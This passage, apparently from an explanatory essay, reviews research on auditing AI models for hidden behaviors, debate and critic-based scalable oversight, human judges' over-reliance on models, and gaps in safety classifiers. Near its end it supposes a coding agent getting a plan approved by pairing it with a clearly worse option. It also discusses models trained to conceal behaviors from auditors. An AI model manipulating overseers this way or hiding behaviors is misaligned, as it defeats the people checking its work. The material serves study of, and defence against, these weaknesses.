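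Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic, turned a fixed set of 106 prepared scenarios into long conversations with each target model. When the auditing agent could read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations, its overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect depended on the behavior. The agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. For models that withhold information from users who might harm animals, its success fell from 60 of 64 audits to 37.

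The scenarios mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage, so they covered some behaviors much better than others. In audits where the agent had the summaries, it tested the target directly only about a third as often as before. In half of those audits, it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised on its own. The agent could ignore the summaries, so this was a weaker restriction than a forced choice, and a stronger agent might handle them better. Even so, reading the summaries first made the agent less likely to find behaviors they didn't mention.

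Activation oracles also had mixed results here. The agent did better with an oracle than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors, sometimes by a large margin. In one group of models that are selectively skeptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an oracle.

### Questionnaires about values

An auditor could also ask the target model itself. Researchers have given language models many questionnaires designed for people, partly because the answers are easy to count. This method assumes that a model's choice among given options predicts how it behaves without them.

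Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*, challenged this kind of audit using the Political Compass Test, in which people agree or disagree with 62 statements and have no neutral option. Many models refused to pick a side unless the prompt forced them to, and small changes in wording could reverse their answers. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

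They then had two models write opinion pieces and similar texts about the same statements. GPT-3.5 disagreed in writing with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in multiple choice, and a Mistral model did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. The writing prompts also demanded a clear position, so the freedom to stay neutral doesn't explain the difference. The one-way pattern suggests that the multiple-choice format made these models more likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

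Both models are now very old, but later research has found similar gaps. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the values and personality traits of eight open models twice, once from standard questionnaires and once from the probabilities the models gave to prepared replies to everyday questions. Two questionnaires on the same subject produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Average correlations between the questionnaire and reply rankings ranged from 0.11 to 0.31.

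A likely reason is that a questionnaire makes its purpose obvious. A model can recognize that a statement is about kindness and give the answer that sounds best, while a request for advice about a difficult sister contains no such hint. When the researchers rewrote the statements to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. The replies in this study also came from a fixed set, so it compares two closed measures and doesn't show what the models would have written.

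In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with open-ended behavior. They observed AI agents on 86 everyday tasks, with a simulated user who could answer questions and ask for changes. They classified 23 aspects of each agent's behavior, including whether it asks questions before it starts and whether it states its assumptions. Then they asked 14 of the models to pick the option that best described their own typical behavior, repeating each question ten times with the options shuffled.

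The models' most frequent choice matched their most common behavior in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best with 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was barely above chance with 34.8%. If the models could report a share k of their habits and guessed on the rest, the same correction as for the logic puzzles gives k + (1 − k) / 3 = 0.509, so k is roughly a quarter. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the model that classified the behavior agreed with human judges only 84% of the time. It may also be lower, because a model could do better than chance by describing how assistants generally behave.

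How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which replies the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then had them choose between two actions in dilemmas where those values conflict. When both parts allowed only two answers, the two resulting rankings of values often had little in common. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, the correlation between the rankings for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because the extra options removed comparisons on which the model had no firm preference.

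Allowing the same neutral replies in the dilemmas had the opposite effect, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues exclude neutral replies from the rankings, and some models gave them in almost every dilemma, so little remained to compare. The forced choice had therefore been producing preferences that those models didn't express when they had an alternative, and the low correlation isn't evidence that they contradict their stated values.

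Other recent results are mixed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that for several traits, the more strongly a model agreed with a statement, the less it tended to show the corresponding behavior. According to *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), questionnaire answers correspond only weakly to choices in realistic scenarios, for both people and models. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), ten models gave less weight to abstract values and more to practical and personal ones when they faced a concrete conflict. On average across the values, about eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction. If that holds up, an auditor might partly correct for the shift, although the 2025 comparison of questionnaires with prepared replies found hardly any shifts that all its models shared.

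The best evidence in favor of self-reports comes from *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). Models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, and in separate sessions they chose between two tasks and carried one out. When a model consistently chose the same task, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. When its choice varied, the ratings didn't differ significantly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also had models perform the tasks they chose, and found that 20 leading models had similar preferences.

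These self-reports may work better because they concern a specific task instead of a general trait, and because the behavior they predict is a choice between two options. Neither is true when an audit is looking for an unknown habit. A questionnaire can suggest what to investigate, but a model that has learned to conceal a behavior, like those in *AuditBench*, is likely to pick the harmless option because of its training.

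### From open search to closed tests

An auditor can search with open questions first, then use closed questions to test whatever the search finds. The search should combine guesses from several independent attempts. One agent found the skepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits, so a single audit would probably have missed it. The auditor should withhold the results of any fixed set of scenarios until the agent has written down its own guesses, because seeing those results first can narrow the search.

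Sixteen audits with ten guesses each can produce up to 160 hypotheses, most of them wrong. Suppose one is true, and the auditor's test detects a real behavior 90% of the time and wrongly flags an absent one 5% of the time. On average, the test will flag 0.9 true hypotheses and about 8 false ones (159 × 0.05), so only about one flagged hypothesis in ten is true. Repeating the test with new prompts leaves an average of 0.81 true and 0.4 false hypotheses if the errors in the two rounds are independent, so about two thirds of those that pass both rounds are true.

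A good closed test lets the target model write freely and has a person or program judge the result by choosing from fixed labels. To test whether a model is selectively skeptical of AI regulation, the auditor could request assessments of a hundred AI bills and a hundred equally strict food safety bills. A judge who doesn't know the hypothesis then labels each assessment as favorable, unfavorable, balanced or impossible to classify. More unfavorable labels for the AI bills would be evidence of selective skepticism, since a model that is critical of all regulation would assess both groups similarly.

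An auditor who uses an activation oracle at this stage should list the suspected behavior with several plausible alternatives and a "none of these" option. The auditor should also ask the same question with activations from unrelated texts and with no activations. If the oracle picks the suspected behavior just as often in those conditions, its answer isn't evidence about the target.

Each test needs two kinds of control. A positive control is a model known to have the behavior, such as one of the published *AuditBench* models, and shows whether the test can detect it. The second control is the same base model without the added training, which is used to measure false alarms. The positive controls should include models trained hard against confessing, because tools failed most often on those. If a test misses the behavior in such a model, the audit report should list a negative result on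 the new model as inconclusive.

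## Judging between given answers in the oversight of AI work

An audit looks for patterns across all of a model's behavior. Supervisors also have to check individual pieces of its work, such as a proof, a program or a research plan, including some they couldn't produce themselves. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, because the checking has to keep working as models become more capable than the people or programs that check them. In many experiments on scalable oversight, the supervisor chooses between two given answers.

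### Why two answers

Choosing between given answers often takes less work than solving the problem. Someone who would not have found the bug in a long program can often confirm it once another person points to the line. Researchers who know the right answer can also score a judge's choice without interpreting it, and developers can train a model by rewarding the answers the judge picks.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. The hope is that if an answer is false, the opposing model will find a weak point in it, and the judge will have to check only that point. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge can question the model before deciding. Researchers use consultancy mainly to compare with debate, since it resembles the ordinary situation of reading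 a confident explanation when nobody argues the other side.

In most tests of both methods, researchers give the judge one right answer and one wrong one. This helps the judge a great deal, because a fatal error in either answer shows that the other is right.

Suppose a judge finds the error in a wrong proof 60% of the time and never objects to a correct one. Given one proof of each kind, the judge picks the correct one 80% of the time, 60% by finding the error and 20% by guessing. Now suppose both proofs are wrong and the judge may reject both. If the judge finds each error independently, it finds both only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, a judge who still expects one proof to be correct approves a wrong one.

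### Assigned sides and chosen sides

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine collections. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. In three of the collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked that their quotations came from it. In the other six, which included math, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

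At first the researchers assigned the sides, so the consultant argued for the right answer in half of the runs and the wrong one in the other half. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is a harder test.

When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though letting the judge read the article helped more. On the text questions without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

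A model in real use would argue for the answer it considers right. To approximate this, the researchers kept only the transcripts in which the model was assigned to argue for the answer it gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was right for 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the image questions.

A judge who always agrees with such an adviser gets the same score as the adviser, so overall accuracy says little about whether the judge checks anything. If the adviser is right on a share *a* of the questions,

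judge's accuracy = a × (accuracy when the adviser is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the adviser is wrong)

When the adviser is right 84% of the time (*a* = 0.84), a judge who always agrees scores 84% but catches none of the adviser's mistakes. A judge who accepts 92% of the adviser's right answers and rejects 42% of its wrong ones also scores 84%.

When Kenton and colleagues split their results this way, consultancy looked much worse than the totals suggested. A consultant convinced judges about as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Judges did slightly worse with debate than with consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, and much better when it hadn't. Both methods used the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference, although the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than average for the judge too.

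This matters for training because a judge who approves wrong answers rewards the model for giving them. But the experiment tested only models instructed to debate, and none trained with the judge's verdicts as a reward.

The researchers also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about common misconceptions. In half of these, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the "wrong" answer found a reading that supported it. So even a test that depends on each question having exactly one right answer can include questions that have more than one.

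### People who expect the model to be right

A human supervisor who has heard that a model is usually right may give too much weight to whatever supports its answer, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies, reported in *Confirmation bias*.

In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants knew the answers. They made a first guess and then questioned GPT-3.5. In an earlier test by the researchers, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it.

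Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting its original answer every time would have given 75%. According to the published counts, the model's original answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants got 72 of these right, or 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the other 576 cases, where the original answer was right, they were right about 82% of the time. The 38% overstates their ability to catch mistakes, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

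Reading arguments for both options did not significantly improve participants' accuracy overall. It made them more accurate in cases where the model had been wrong, as debate did for the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study. The comparison limited to those cases wasn't part of the original plan, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Participants in the first study spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. In the second study, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions over several weeks and were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and they knew its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

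The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so some 1,700 hours of planned research did no better than accepting every answer without checking it. In both groups, the research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Experts who reviewed the lists thought that for each wrong answer, at least one of the six suggested points would probably lead a layperson toward the right answer. But this was often true of fewer than half of the points, and the participants had no way of knowing which ones.

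An experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had given more hopeful results, with people and a model together doing better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and concluded that the participants' own knowledge probably explains part of the success. Suppose someone knows the answer to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on any kind of question. Together they score

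0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%

This beats the model by 7.5 percentage points, although the person hasn't evaluated any of its arguments. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

### One answer and a critic

A judge can also assess a single answer instead of choosing between two. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer model writes a solution to a problem. A critic then states whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. One of these labels always applies, whereas two rival solutions can both be wrong. But a verdict of "incorrect" leaves the judge without a solution.

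The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from pairs of colored grids. They compared this kind of debate with consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". If 80% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 44%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

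The last two columns of the table show how often judges worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict, instead of only summarizing what the other models had written.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Own check, no critic | Own check, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
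| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt. In the first row, a simpler prompt halved the gain to 7.3 points.

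Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to test the critic's objections instead of accepting them without checking. The experiment covered only five pairings. Both conditions held in the first three and neither held in the last two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more.

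A model that is better at checking solutions than at solving problems isn't necessarily a useful critic. The proposers solved 60% to 74% of the problems, and the same models labeled 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. This gap was also present in the two pairings where the critic was useless. Part of it comes from guessing, as it did with the basketball scores.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, removing all the later speeches left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so a builder can skip the later rounds. Having a second consultant defend its own solution didn't have the same effect. In one of the two pairings where the researchers tried it, the judge did significantly worse.

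The critic helps less when the judge is stronger. It raised macro-F1 from 69.2% to 83.3% for the Qwen judge in the first row, but only from 80.5% to 83.7% for the larger Qwen model. The method therefore seems most useful when the judge is clearly weaker than the models it oversees, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

In the three successful pairings, though, the judges' scores with a critic were within three points of the critic's own, so using the critic's verdict directly would have produced labels of about the same quality. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, and none of the critics in this experiment were. The proposer and critic were also the same model in every pairing, so they probably shared some blind spots. Most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions.

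### Choosing without the necessary judgment

A computer can check programs and solutions to puzzles, but not research plans. Reducing the decision to two plans doesn't make a judge reliable if it can't tell which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in response to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time.

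The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time and the weakest about 41%, while guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Seeing both proposals together hardly helped Fable 5 match the researchers' judgments. When it scored each proposal without seeing the other, and the program compared the scores, the result matched theirs 58% of the time.

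Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy of 60% implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. In those 18 pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to concentrate on that. When the researchers removed the question, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The order of the two proposals also affected the models' choices, as in other multiple-choice tests.

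The right answers are uncertain too. Before the discussions, two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when the first researcher was strongly confident, and rose further when the scores were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues gave the test fairly clear right answers by leaving out the pairs that lacked them, but a supervisor choosing between real projects can't leave out the unclear pairs.

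A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The published schedule gave researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so the objection is a fair reason not to treat 77% as the limit of human judgment. It is less convincing as an explanation of the models' results, since most of them did no better when allowed to reason at greater length.

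Models do much better at research decisions when experiments show which choice was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison with *TASTE* is loose, because the models and the skills differ. But a model that can learn from experimental results doesn't have to guess what a group of researchers would prefer, and low agreement with those researchers doesn't prove that the model's choices would turn out worse.

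### Safety filters with a fixed list of harms

Many AI services use a safety classifier, a separate model that reads each request or answer and decides whether to block it. These classifiers often choose from a fixed list of categories, such as weapons, fraud, self-harm and "safe". If a type of harm is missing from the list, the classifier will tend to label it "safe", and the request goes through without anyone looking at it. This mistake is harder to catch than a similar one by the diagnosis classifiers described earlier, because a doctor may notice when a patient with an unlisted disease is assigned a different one.

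The usual accuracy figures can hide this. In an invented example, 1,000 harmful requests reach a service, 900 of them in listed categories and 100 of a new kind. The classifier catches 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, because those 20% happen to resemble something on the list. It catches 855 + 20 = 875 requests, or 87.5%, but would score 95% on a test built from the same list. Of the 125 harmful requests that get through, 80 are of the new kind, almost two thirds of the failures, although that kind makes up only a tenth of the harmful requests.

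A developer can estimate the second figure before a new kind of harm appears by leaving one category out of the training data, training the classifier on the rest, and measuring how much of the missing category it still catches. Repeating this for every category gives a range. The classifier will probably do well on categories that resemble others on the list. For example, one trained on phishing emails may recognize a fraudulent phone script. The developer also has to measure false alarms on harmless but unusual requests, because a classifier that flags everything unfamiliar would catch all of the missing category.

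An "other harm" category lets a classifier label new cases that fit no other category, but the classifier needs varied examples to learn it, and a person has to read the cases given that label. Developers can instead give a language model a written policy with each request. They can then add a category by writing a paragraph rather than retraining, although someone still has to think of the category first.

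### Who writes the options

Whoever writes the list of options decides which mistakes the judge can notice. For example, a company that tests its own filter can raise the filter's score by leaving out a category it handles badly. In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the researchers supplied both answers, and the model could at most choose which one to defend. But in everyday use, the system being supervised often writes the options itself.

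Suppose a coding agent has run out of disk space and asks its user whether to (A) delete last year's backups or (B) delete all the test data. The user decides that the backups matter less and picks A. Nobody raises a third option, moving the backups to cheaper storage. The user may have chosen sensibly between the two, but coverage was zero because neither option was a good one, and the agent had chosen the options. An agent could get a particular plan approved by pairing it with one that is clearly worse, and the record would show that a person had approved the decision.

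The same weakness affects training. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict the choice. A common formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a reward r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the softmax from earlier, with two options. It predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time whether the rewards for A and B are 2 and 1 or −5 and −6, because only the difference between the rewards affects the result. A reward model therefore can't learn from two-way choices alone whether both answers were good or both were harmful. It needs other information, such as separate ratings of each answer or comparisons with a reference answer that people have already judged acceptable.

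For decisions like the one about the backups, the program that shows the options can add "neither" and "do nothing for now" itself, as KnowNo adds "an option not listed here" to the robot's proposals. Another model, preferably from a different developer, can propose alternatives without seeing the agent's options. This requires an extra call and sometimes produces useless suggestions, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

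Adding a "neither" option helps only if supervisors use it. An organization can test this by occasionally planting a pair of unacceptable options and counting how often supervisors reject both. If supervisors approve one of the two in 20 of 50 planted pairs, their approval is weak evidence that a plan is safe, even if they nearly always pick the better of two reasonable plans. The planted pairs have to look like the agent's ordinary proposals, and the program has to block any planted action from running.
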